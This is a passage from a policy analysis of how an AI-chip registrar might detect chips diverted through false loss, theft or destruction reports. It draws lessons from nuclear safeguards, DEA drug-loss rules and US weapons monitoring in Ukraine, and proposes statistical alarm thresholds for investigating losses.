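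The argument is also weaker for older chips. A hundred B300s are worth about $7 million at the American price, while 100 old A100s might be worth $400,000, so an owner will reasonably spend less on guarding the A100s. Older chips also have less computing power, but the gap may be smaller than the gap in price. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, so a little over three A100s match one H100. At the resellers' prices, three A100s would cost roughly $9,000 to $14,000, at most about half of Stoa's price for an H100. Someone assembling a hidden cluster could therefore get more computing power per dollar from old chips, and might find them less carefully guarded. At Stoa's own A100 price, old chips no longer offer more computing power per dollar, which is another reason to want better data on actual sales.

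### When a false loss report pays

A simple model shows how these prices affect an owner who is choosing between a lawful sale and a false loss report. The false report pays when

F + I − pD > L

where F is what a forbidden buyer pays for the chip, I is any insurance payout, p is the chance of being caught, D is the penalty per chip, and L is the lawful resale price.

Suppose F is $25,000, I is $10,000 and L is $15,000. The owner gains $20,000 by lying, so the expected penalty has to exceed $20,000. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the penalty has to be more than $400,000 per chip.

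The next table uses reported prices instead and leaves out insurance. The second probability, 25 percent, is close to Epoch AI's median guess for the share of diverted computing power that somebody detects. The chance of catching a false loss report could be quite different.

| Chip | Lawful price | Price in China | Gain from diversion | Penalty needed at 5% | Penalty needed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
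| A100, mid-2026 | $9,500 | $11,000 | $1,500 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| H100 at double the lawful price | $26,000 | $52,000 | $26,000 | $520,000 | $104,000 |
| B300, April 2026 | $69,000 | $125,000 | $56,000 | $1.1 million | $220,000 |
| B300, October 2026 | $69,000 | $310,000 | $240,000 | $4.8 million | $960,000 |

The H100 row is the least certain. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, and the table applies the higher figure to Stoa's price. The B300 rows use one-eighth of the price of a new server. All the Chinese prices are quotes, so the true gains are probably smaller.

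Even so, the penalties needed vary more than a hundredfold between an A100 and a B300, so a fixed fine per chip would be far too harsh for the A100 or far too weak for the B300. American law partly deals with this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil fine for a large shipment at twice the value of the transaction. If the authorities always imposed that maximum and caught a quarter of offenders, the expected fine would be half the price a forbidden buyer pays. Fines alone would then deter owners as long as forbidden buyers paid less than double the lawful price. That was just about true for the B300 in April and clearly false by October. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, fines alone would fail once forbidden buyers paid more than about 11 percent above the lawful price.

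Besides fines, criminal violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison, and a company can lose its access to new chips. For a large company, the threat of losing that access probably outweighs everything else in the model. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on capital equipment in fiscal 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Diverting 1,000 B300s at October's quoted prices would have brought it an extra $240 million, or 0.2 percent of that spending, which is far too little to justify risking its supply of chips. But a front company with no other business has almost nothing to lose, and its directors may live where US prosecutors can't reach them.

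The owners of an indebted company have an additional incentive to sell its chips secretly. If the company is about to default, the proceeds of a lawful sale go to its lender, so L is close to zero for the owners, but they could keep the money from a secret sale.

Insurance also weakens the effect of resale value. If the policy pays the chip's full market value, the payout (I) equals the lawful price (L) and cancels it out, because the owner receives the lawful price from the insurer on top of what the illegal buyer pays. But a claim gives the insurer a financial reason to investigate. In the April B300 example, with a penalty of $1.1 million per chip, a $69,000 payout is worth claiming only if the claim raises the chance of being caught by less than about 6 percentage points, so a cautious diverter might not claim.

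The model ignores dislike of risk and moral objections, both of which presumably stop many owners. It also treats a sale as the only lawful alternative. For an owner who could keep renting the chips out, L should be the value of that income, which may well exceed the resale price. In a shortage, this income partly offsets the incentive created by higher illegal sale prices.

### Which losses become rarer

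The argument works for some kinds of loss and fails for others.

| Kind of loss | Likely effect of high resale value |
|---|---|
| Scrapping working chips in bulk | Much rarer, if the chips have a lawful second-hand market |
| Mislaying chips | Rarer, though less so for old chips |
| Breakdowns, fires and floods | Little change |
| Theft by outsiders | Unclear, because owners guard more and thieves try harder |
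| Theft by employees | Possibly more common, because the employee keeps the gain |
| False reports by large, established owners | Rare, mainly because they have so much to lose |
| False reports by front companies or owners near default | More common when forbidden buyers pay more than lawful ones |

A registrar should therefore treat reports of bulk destruction and reports of theft differently. Shredding 1,000 working H100s means giving up about $26 million, so the registrar has good reason to doubt an owner who reports doing it, unless a secrecy rule required it. The chips' value doesn't cast doubt on a theft report in the same way, because a theft victim doesn't choose to lose them.

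Better guarding would also make the remaining reports more likely to be false. For example, if 1 percent of owners suffer a genuine large loss each year and 0.1 percent invent one, one large report in 11 is false. If the chips' value leads owners to guard them so well that genuine losses fall to 0.2 percent, while invented losses stay at 0.1 percent, one in three is false.

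## How do rules for nuclear material, drugs and weapons treat losses?

Nobody has run a register of AI chips, but governments have decades of experience with losses of other goods that they don't want diverted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a fixed quantity of nuclear material. Under American drug rules, the owner uses a list of factors to judge whether a loss is significant. The United States expects a report whenever Ukraine loses a sensitive American weapon.

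A duty to report every loss seems the most practical rule for chips, because owners can count them exactly. But Ukraine's experience suggests that such reports help little if they arrive late and nobody checks them.

### Nuclear material

Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. As Baker explains, they must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the declarations. Operators divide their facilities into accounting zones. From time to time they measure what is in each zone and compare it with their books. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

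material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a zone starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and then measures 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be zero in zones where operators handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigation. Some difference is normal in zones where a plant dissolves or mixes the material, because measurements are imperfect. The glossary gives a typical error of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 percent is 80 kg.

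The IAEA judges amounts of nuclear material against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. The 80 kg of expected error at the large reprocessing plant is ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't protect such a plant, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

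The significant quantity is a detection target for inspectors, not the point at which a state has to report a loss. Inspectors aim to visit often enough, and check thoroughly enough, to notice if a state diverts one significant quantity, whether all at once or a little at a time. How often they visit depends partly on how quickly the state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

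The choice of quantity is debatable. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because its assumptions about the adversary differ from the IAEA's. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore thinks the cost makes any change politically difficult. The uranium values have stayed the same since 1980.

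Losses have separate reporting limits. A state must send the IAEA a "special report" if it loses more material than an agreed limit, or if the seals, cameras or containers used to guard the material change unexpectedly. The IAEA and each state set these limits in detailed arrangements that usually stay confidential. In the United States, *Special reports*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the facilities concerned to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately in these cases. Most facilities have a limit written into their licences, but those covered by an agreement on US territories in the Caribbean must report any loss.

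An even stricter US domestic rule, the NRC's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, requires anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium to report any loss or theft within an hour of discovering it. The deadline doesn't apply to measured waste, such as contaminated filters, or to ordinary differences between recorded and actual stock.

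The IAEA stops tracking nuclear material only after it decides that the material has been used up, diluted beyond use or made practically impossible to recover. Waste that is currently too hard to recover is stored but stays under safeguards. MIRI's draft treaty would treat broken chips much the same way.

An inquiry usually starts with a mismatch between the operator's records, the state's reports and what inspectors see. If nobody can find an innocent explanation, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing. It also treats tampering with its equipment or refusing to let inspectors in as a possible sign of diversion.

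The glossary's list of ways to hide a diversion includes using dummy fuel assemblies, much like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. A state might also borrow material from another facility during an inspection, or exaggerate how much it has thrown away, just as a chip owner might falsely report that chips were shredded.

Nuclear inspections have a good record where inspectors have had strong powers. In 2023, Baker found no known major failures of the strongest version of the system, which makes it easier for inspectors to investigate suspected secret sites. An older version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

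Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when they lose access to it, as happened in Iran. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained more than ten significant quantities. A year after the bombing, the agency could no longer tell how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

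Reporting rules haven't solved this. In November 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it had to report on the bombed sites and their material "without delay" (IAEA (2026)). Iran had agreed in September to a process for resuming inspections, but ended that agreement after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By June 2026 it still hadn't told the agency what had happened to the uranium (Al-Monitor (2026)). In November, inspectors still couldn't return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

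The agency knows what uranium it has lost track of but can't tell whether the uranium is under rubble or somewhere else. A registrar could face the same problem with chips after a missile strike on a data center.

### Controlled drugs

American pharmacies, hospitals, doctors and distributors that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They record the quantities they receive and supply, without identifying individual tablets, and take stock at least every two years. They must count the most tightly controlled drugs exactly, but can often estimate the contents of an opened bottle of less tightly controlled ones.

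Under 21 CFR 1301.76 (eCFR, *Other security controls for practitioners*), pharmacies and other practitioners must report every theft and every "significant" loss of controlled substances. They must notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering the theft or loss, then file a detailed form within 45 days. DEA's *Reports by Registrants of Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2005) makes clear that they must report a theft even if the police catch the thief and recover the drugs.

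The rule gives no number for a significant loss. The owner has to consider, among other things:

- how much is missing, relative to the type of business
- which drugs are missing
- whether the loss points to particular people with access, or to some unusual activity
- whether there is a pattern of losses, whether they look random, and what came of efforts to resolve them
- whether the drugs are likely candidates for diversion
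- local trends, and other signs that someone might divert them

U.S. Pharmacist, a trade magazine, quotes two of the DEA's examples. Losing a bottle of 100 tablets would be significant for a pharmacy but perhaps not for a large distributor, and repeated small losses can be significant together even if none would be alone. The magazine adds that a small pharmacy might not notice two or three missing oxycodone tablets a day, but after three or four weeks the total could suggest that an employee is stealing.

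The rule doesn't say which reports the DEA must investigate, so that is also a matter of judgement. In practice, the owner's judgement matters most, because the DEA may never hear about a loss that the owner considers insignificant. This system depends on the pharmacist being honest, because a dishonest one can use the factors as an excuse not to report a loss.

21 CFR Part 1317 sets separate rules for destroying drugs. A business that destroys drugs from its stock must make them "non-retrievable", meaning permanently changed so that nobody can use them. Incineration can meet this standard, but flushing tablets down a toilet or mixing them with coffee grounds doesn't. When the business destroys the drugs on its own premises, two of its employees must watch and sign the record. Companies that collect unwanted drugs for disposal must destroy them within 30 days of receiving them.

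The standard for destroying drugs is strict, but both witnesses can work for the owner. Having two witnesses makes it harder for one employee to steal drugs and record them as destroyed. It does much less to stop an owner who wants to lie, which is the main worry with chips.

There seems to be no official evaluation of how many drug losses go unreported, so it is hard to say how well the drug rules work. FDA Law Blog's *DEA Fine-Tunes the Theft and Significant Loss Reporting Two-Step* (2023) refers to businesses that reported losses late, incompletely or not at all. Mazina (2025), in *Important requirements when reporting drug theft to DEA*, finds that some pharmacies file the detailed form within a day but forget the separate written notice, and face penalties even though the DEA knew about the loss. Mazina is a lawyer who represents such pharmacies, so the examples may not be typical. But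 they suggest that a chip register should use one form that owners can start on the first day and finish later.

### American weapons in Ukraine

The US Defense Department monitors what foreign governments do with American weapons, and applies "enhanced" monitoring to the most sensitive ones. For Ukraine, enhanced monitoring covered eight types of item in 2023: night vision devices, Javelin and Stinger missiles, the launch units for each, Switchblade missiles, and two kinds of air-to-air missile. Officials track each item by serial number, so this is the closest of the three systems to a chip register.

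The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found in its *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion worth of items in June 2023, or 59 percent of the $1.699 billion total. Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024) explains that nobody had scanned the items and entered them in the database within the required 90 days. The overdue share had fallen by 27 percent since February. An overdue inventory means that nobody has recently confirmed where a weapon is, not that it is missing.

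Ukraine must report every lost or destroyed item, whatever its value, but the deadline has changed twice, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024). The usual peacetime rule requires immediate notice and a written report within 30 days. In December 2022, when fighting prevented normal inspections, the United States and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send a single report within four days instead. Ukraine never met that deadline. In November 2023, the two countries agreed on notice "as soon as practicable and at least quarterly", followed by a report once Ukraine had investigated.

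By then Ukraine had reported 2,122 items lost or destroyed, worth about $62.2 million. That averages about $29,000 each, close to the price of an AI chip, although a night vision device costs far less than a missile. Reports that gave a date for the loss came an average of 301 days after it. One batch of night vision devices was destroyed in March 2022, and Ukraine reported it 599 days later.

DoD OIG attributed much of the delay to the rules. The deadlines and requested details varied between documents, and four days wasn't long enough for the Ukrainian military to investigate. The agreements weren't binding, although one official said ignoring them could affect decisions about future supplies.

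Many of the reports were also too vague to be useful. Only about 5 percent of the items in the first notices had a tentative date of loss. The inspector general's staff used the place, date and circumstances of each loss to try to work out which items the Russians might have captured. They found signs of possible capture for about 4 percent of the items and could rule out capture for 6.6 percent. They didn't have enough information to judge the other 89.4 percent.

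In one case, soldiers under shelling left night vision devices at a command post near Severodonetsk in March 2022. They didn't know whether the devices had been destroyed or captured, and Russia occupied the city in June. A register that offered only "destroyed" and "lost" would not record the most important point, that an adversary may have the equipment.

Ukraine's military investigated every loss, but the American office in Kyiv did little to check the results. Its staff told the inspector general that they didn't question the reports because they saw them as Ukraine's internal business. The staff mainly used the reports to update the database, which listed both lost and destroyed items as "inactive". Another Defense Department agency looked for signs of misuse and passed suspicious cases to the State Department, which had found no violations by October 2023. The inspector general also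 knew of no substantiated case of deliberate diversion, but the evaluation did not cover whether any had occurred. Because most reports contained so little information, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nothing was diverted.

Regular stock counts tracked losses better than separate loss reports. Until July 2023, 99.4 percent of the items that Ukraine reported lost were night vision devices. After the American office also began counting losses shown in Ukraine's quarterly inventories, more than half of the newly reported items were other equipment, including missiles and launchers. Some of the change may reflect the fighting, but the inspector general thought the new figures were more accurate. By March 2024, the office was also checking new inventories against earlier reports and finding items whose status didn't match.

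All these figures are from 2024 or earlier. The DoD inspector general published a fifth evaluation, *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine*, in December 2024, and monitoring may have improved since then.

### How the three kinds of rule would treat the same losses

The table applies each approach to four losses of AI chips. The fixed limit of 100 chips per incident is only an illustration.

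| Loss | Fixed limit of 100 | Owner judges by listed factors | Report every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackers take 300 chips from a company with 10,000 | Reported | Reported, like every theft | Reported |
| The same company can't find two spare chips a week, for a year | Never reported | Reported, if the owner notices the pattern and is honest | 104 chips reported |
| Eight of a small laboratory's 16 chips go missing | Not reported | Reported, because half the stock is gone | Reported |
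| 45 of the company's chips break down during the year | Not reported | Probably not reported | 45 chips reported |

A fixed limit is easy to understand and enforce, but someone who knows that the limit is 100 chips, for example, can divert 99 at a time. The IAEA partly deals with this by looking for small diversions that add up over a period, and a chip register could also total losses over time.

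A list of factors is more flexible and would catch the small laboratory. It would also let a registrar treat the loss of B300s as more serious than the loss of old A100s. But if owners decide which losses are significant, those with something to hide will report the fewest.

Requiring owners to report every item means they no longer decide which ones to report, but it produces many reports. Roughly 100,000 AI chips may need replacing worldwide each year. That is about 80 times the number of weapons Ukraine reported lost per year, and the Americans struggled to analyse those losses.

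A register can combine these approaches. Owners could report every missing or dead chip, and the registrar could use factors like the DEA's, or a fixed quantity, to decide which reports to investigate. The registrar would then know about smaller losses even if the threshold for an investigation were high. American nuclear rules already combine a duty to report any theft with inspections planned around a much larger quantity.

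### What carries over to chips

Chips are easier to account for than most nuclear material because they can be counted, while bulk material has to be measured with some error. The IAEA's rule for countable items, that none should be missing and any discrepancy needs an explanation, therefore seems right for chips. The explanation may be innocent, such as a mistyped serial number or a chip in the wrong storeroom. But a diverter can't blame measurement error, and is more likely to invent a breakdown, a theft or the chip's destruction. The operators of a chip register should therefore spend more of their effort checking recorded removals than a nuclear inspector at a reprocessing plant would.

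Chips also have individual identities. A state can cover a shortage of plutonium at one site by borrowing from another, because one kilogram looks much like the next. An owner can't easily do this with working chips whose secret keys are well protected. Once the chips stop working, inspectors have to rely on labels to identify them.

The number of chips and owners is a bigger obstacle. The IAEA deals with governments, and the office in Kyiv dealt with one army. AI chips are commercial goods that companies buy by the million and resell across borders. Drugs are the best comparison for scale, since American pharmacies handle billions of tablets a year and the DEA relies on them to keep their own records. But the DEA can inspect a pharmacy's records and take away its registration, which would usually close the business. The United States has less power over a chip owner in Malaysia, and may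 be as reluctant to question a friendly government's reports as it was in Ukraine.

Chips also lose their importance much faster than nuclear material. The uranium missing in Iran will be about as dangerous in 2036 as it is now, while a stolen H100 will probably be of little interest by then. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a chip loses about a quarter of its value relative to new chips in 301 days, the average delay in Ukraine's reports. A thief could use the chip throughout that delay, so late reports are especially harmful for chips. A registrar can eventually stop looking for old chips, whereas the IAEA can't write off plutonium just because it is old. Fast ageing is also a reason to schedule regular reviews of any fixed quantity, because a number of chips that matters today may not matter in five years.

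Finally, chips give off no radiation. Border guards can sometimes detect smuggled nuclear material from outside a truck, and inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of enriched uranium long after someone has moved the material. A switched-off chip in a box leaves no such trace, and an empty rack doesn't show where its chips went. Investigators would have to rely more on paperwork, witnesses and whatever the owner reported in the first few days. The Ukrainian reports show how little investigators can work out later if nobody writes down when and where an item was lost.

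## How large or unusual must a loss be before it is investigated?

No published proposal specifies how many chips must be missing before someone investigates. *OHGOOD* refers only to "large numbers". CNAS's 2025 paper advises chip designers to investigate and tell BIS whenever a "notable batch" goes missing, but gives no number. Its 100-item threshold applies to reporting moves, not to investigating losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and leaves for later research the question of what should trigger a response.

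A registrar therefore has to derive a trigger from other figures. It could investigate a loss because of what the missing chips could do, because the owner is losing more chips than chance would explain, because small losses have added up, or because the loss itself looks suspicious. Each approach misses some losses that another would catch, so a workable rule would probably combine them.

### What the missing chips could do

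A fixed threshold, like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, is based on the harm that the missing goods could cause. For AI chips, the usual measure of that harm is the number of arithmetic operations they could perform in training a model. Scher and colleagues propose requiring approval and monitoring for training runs of more than 10²² operations and banning those of more than 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

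Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is meant to fit these figures. MIRI's notes on the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, a fast format with low precision, and achieve half their maximum speed. An H100's maximum in this format is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would perform

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

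At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 7 days to reach 10²² operations and 2 years to reach 10²⁴. The notes also give practical reasons for choosing 16. Few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and smaller clusters would be harder to find. According to the notes, the limit might have to fall to 8.

MIRI set the 16-chip threshold for chips that work together in one cluster, so it fits losses poorly. Someone could combine chips that went missing from several owners. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that clusters below the threshold can also add up to a prohibited training run, and proposes amending it. For ordinary breakdowns, however, 16 is far too low, because an owner of 20,000 chips would lose that many in about two months at the replacement rate found on the Delta supercomputer. The threshold makes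 more sense for chips that nobody can present than for failed chips still in storage.

Other published figures suggest higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would require licenses for clusters above a certain speed. The threshold is 10¹⁷ operations a second in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and 10¹⁸ in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which would make these thresholds about 100 and 1,000 H100s. The inspections in the 2023 CNAS paper are designed to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips, roughly the number in a large training cluster.

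With Shavit's figure and chips that achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about three-quarters of the figure for DeepSeek-R1. The table applies the same calculation to each line.

| Missing H100s | Source of the number | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
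|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters | 5 × 10²² | 5 years |
| 100 | *A Narrow Path*'s licensing line | 3 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human*'s licensing line | 3 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 10,000 | CNAS's 2023 detection target | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |

The first row gives 5 years and MIRI gives 2, only because MIRI assumes faster arithmetic and heavier use. Any fixed threshold has similar uncertainty.

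A threshold of 10,000 chips seems much too high for a single loss. CNAS chose it to detect smuggling worldwide, and wrote in the same paper that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips a year would reach China. None of the cargo thefts described earlier came close to that threshold, and only the $38 million theft in Reno might have reached 1,000 chips.

Another reason to prefer a low threshold is that if a few hundred chips disappear, the loss report may be the best chance to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, because it needs large and distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100, the installation fits in a 12-meter container. This comes from one analysis of satellite images that included few small sites, and intelligence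 agencies may do better.

### Why a fixed line has to move

Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Rahman cites an estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year. If that continued, a threshold of 1,000 chips, set to prevent the training of a model with a given capability, would have to fall to about 330 after one year, 110 after two, 37 after three and 12 after four, which is below MIRI's current limit.

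Whether the threshold for investigating a loss should fall over time depends on its purpose. A treaty that bans models above a certain capability needs a lower threshold each year, because improving algorithms let developers reach that capability with fewer chips. US export controls are partly meant to keep China behind the leading American companies, which keep using more chips. The number of diverted chips that would let a Chinese developer catch up may therefore rise even as algorithms improve. A registrar serving both purposes would have to use the lower of the two thresholds, and should probably review it every year.

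### More failures than chance would explain

For breakdowns, it is more useful to compare an owner's losses with the baseline loss rate. Suppose an owner has 20,000 chips and 0.45 percent of them need replacing each year, the rate on Delta. The registrar should expect

20,000 × 0.0045 ÷ 12 = 7.5 failures a month.

The actual number will vary. If chips fail independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly k failures in a month when the average is m:

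P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

The registrar adds up the probabilities for 0 to 17 failures, with m = 7.5, and subtracts the total from 1. This leaves 0.0008, so an honest owner would have 18 or more failures by chance in fewer than 1 month in 1,000, or about once a century. The probability of 17 or more is 0.002, so 18 is the lowest alarm threshold that meets the 1-in-1,000 standard.

At CNAS's 2023 guess of 5 percent a year, the expected number rises to 83.3 a month and the alarm threshold to 114. An owner who added 20 false reports a month would average 103, but genuine failures would push the total to 114 or more in about 13 percent of months. The owner would therefore have only about an 18 percent chance of making 240 false reports over a year without setting off the alarm. At 15 false reports a month, or 180 a year, that chance is slightly better than even.

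The bigger danger is that the registrar assumes too high a rate. The last two columns of the table show the most false reports an owner could add each month and still have a better-than-even chance of avoiding the alarm all year.

| Assumed yearly failure rate | Expected failures a month | Alarm | False reports that pass if the rate is right | False reports that pass if the true rate is 0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
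| 0.45% | 7.5 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 32 | 8 | 19 |
| 5% | 83.3 | 114 | 15 | 101 |

If the registrar assumes a 5 percent failure rate when the true rate is 0.45 percent, the owner could hide about 1,200 chips a year, compared with about 60 if the registrar used the true rate. Asking large operators for their replacement records would therefore improve this trigger more than any refinement of the statistics would.

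Setting the expected failure rate too low would cause false alarms instead. The 2023 CNAS paper cites a study of the Titan supercomputer whose data imply that about 28 percent of its GPUs failed each year, roughly seven times the rate in the manufacturer's specification. At that rate, an honest owner of 20,000 chips would report about 470 failures a month and set off any of these alarms every time.

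The formula also assumes that chips fail independently, but a shared defect or the replacement of a whole board can take out many at once. Suppose the average stays at 7.5 chips a month but they always leave service in groups of eight. Three groups in one month would pass 18. The chance of that is about 7 percent, so the honest owner would set off the alarm about once every 14 months.

The registrar can reduce these false alarms by counting incidents instead of chips and by checking with the manufacturer. After an alarm, the registrar should therefore ask about the failures first and investigate only if nobody can explain them.

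The method also works poorly for small owners. A company with 100 chips expects about one failure every two years, so the chance of two in the same month is less than 1 in 1,000, but few registrars would want to send investigators over two failed chips.

A registrar could also use the calculation to spot owners who report too few failures. The chance that 20,000 working chips produce no failures in a month is about 0.06 percent. CNAS's 2025 paper mentions a lack of maintenance requests as one possible sign that a cloud company has sent its chips elsewhere. Idle chips or poor record-keeping could also explain a lack of reported failures, so the registrar would have reason to question the owner but not to accuse it of diversion.

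### Losses that add up

An owner who diverts chips slowly can stay below a monthly threshold. CNAS estimates from news reports that the average Chinese black-market vendor sells about 200 controlled GPUs a year, though some sell far more. One owner could supply an average vendor by diverting 17 chips a month and reporting them lost. That is 51 a quarter, about half the number at which CNAS's draft rule would require even a report.

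Adding up reports over a full year makes false ones easier to detect. The owner of 20,000 chips should have about 90 failures a year, and the same method as before sets the yearly alarm at 122. Someone who added 5 false reports a month had a better-than-even chance of avoiding the monthly alarm, but would average 150 total reports a year and almost certainly be caught. The number of false reports someone could add with an even chance of avoiding detection falls from about 60 a year to about 30.

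Longer periods bring less benefit than the formula suggests. Over three years, the expected number of failures is 270 and the alarm threshold is 323. But if this owner's chips fail at 0.54 percent a year instead of 0.45, failures will average 324, which is above the threshold even with no diversion. The longer the period, the more the alarm depends on whether the baseline is exactly right for that owner. One year seems a reasonable maximum period for counting breakdowns, at least until better data exist.

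The registrar should keep a separate total for chips that nobody can present for inspection, because 10 stolen chips would barely stand out if they were counted with 90 failed ones. The registrar also has less reason to limit this total to one year, since an H100 that vanished in 2025 would still be useful in 2027.

The registrar would need to add up losses across all companies with the same controlling owner. Otherwise, ten front companies could each report 12 missing chips a year and stay below a threshold of 16, despite losing 120 between them. *OHGOOD*'s requirement that buyers declare who really controls them would make these companies easier to identify, although a diverter may lie about that too. Shared directors, addresses or bank accounts could suggest other links.

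Rules against splitting have a precedent. The 2023 CNAS paper notes that the US exemption for low-value exports already forbids exporters from splitting an order to get under the limit, but adds that smugglers could ignore such a rule.

Shavit considers a similar problem, in which several owners each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, and suggests, as one solution, monitoring all the owners as if they were a single large one. A registrar could likewise total loss reports by country, distributor and repair company. If 40 unrelated owners each lost three chips after sending them to the same repairer, the repairer's total of 120 would look odd even though no single owner's total did.

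Links between companies can also be misleading. Dozens of honest companies may rent space in the same data center and lose chips in the same flood. When companies share an address, the registrar should look at their combined losses, then consider why they share it before deciding whether the total is suspicious.

### Circumstances that matter at any size

Some losses deserve attention even if they involve only one chip. Avellar and Grunewald would investigate or audit an owner over a single chip that fails to arrive on request, arrives late or shows signs of tampering. The optional reporting duty in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act also has no minimum number of chips (House Rules Committee, 2026).

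A lack of remains is probably the most useful warning sign in a destruction report. Real destruction normally leaves something to examine, so a lack of remains could expose the false melting reports that Baker warns about. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would require verified decommissioning of every AI chip declared inoperable or obsolete, to prevent quiet resale. Under such a rule, a chip with neither remains nor a decommissioning certificate would stand out immediately.

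Other circumstances are weaker, because they also describe many honest owners.

| Circumstance | Why it raises suspicion | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No remains or certificate | The chip may still work | Cleaners cleared the site after a fire |
| Tampering or a mismatched identity | Someone may have swapped the chip | A repairer moved parts or mixed up labels |
| Repeated reports from one owner or employee | Someone may be removing chips gradually | Poor cooling, or one person files all the reports |
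| A very new model | Forbidden buyers pay the most for it | New models often have early defects |
| A high-risk location | Smugglers already use the route | Most data centers there may be honest |

Location alone would trigger too many investigations. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places where BIS might begin requesting chips, because of the risk of diversion. But an honest owner with 20,000 chips in Malaysia would have about 90 failures a year. If each failure triggered an investigation, investigators would visit that owner about every four days.

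A registrar could deal with this by starting an inquiry when either of the first two circumstances is present, or when at least two of the others are. A missing chip would then qualify if it was a new model in a high-risk location. Those two circumstances would matter little if the owner had returned a broken chip to its manufacturer, because the manufacturer would have it.

### A scheme with three levels

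The scheme below combines the four approaches. Its numbers are illustrative, and a registrar would have to adjust them after seeing real reports. A chip counts as "missing" if its owner reports it lost, stolen, or destroyed with no remains.

| Level | Which reports | What the registrar does |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | An approved party has the dead chip, its identity matches, and the owner's totals are normal | Records it and checks a random 2 percent |
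| Queried | 1 to 15 H100-equivalents are missing; failures exceed the monthly or yearly alarm; evidence is incomplete; or two weaker circumstances apply to a missing chip | Asks for records, with 14 days to reply |
| Investigated | At least 16 H100-equivalents are missing within a year across linked owners; the owner can't answer a query; or there are signs of deliberate tampering | Opens a case and sends someone to the site |

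Under this scheme, the registrar would immediately investigate the hijacking of a truck carrying 300 H100s. If an owner reported 25 failures in one month, the registrar would ask the manufacturer about them, and could close the matter if the manufacturer had received all 25 chips and found a common defect. The registrar would open a single investigation into the ten front companies that each lost 12 chips.

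Because the threshold is measured in H100-equivalents, about 50 missing A100s would count the same as 16 missing H100s. The registrar would query smaller losses of either chip.

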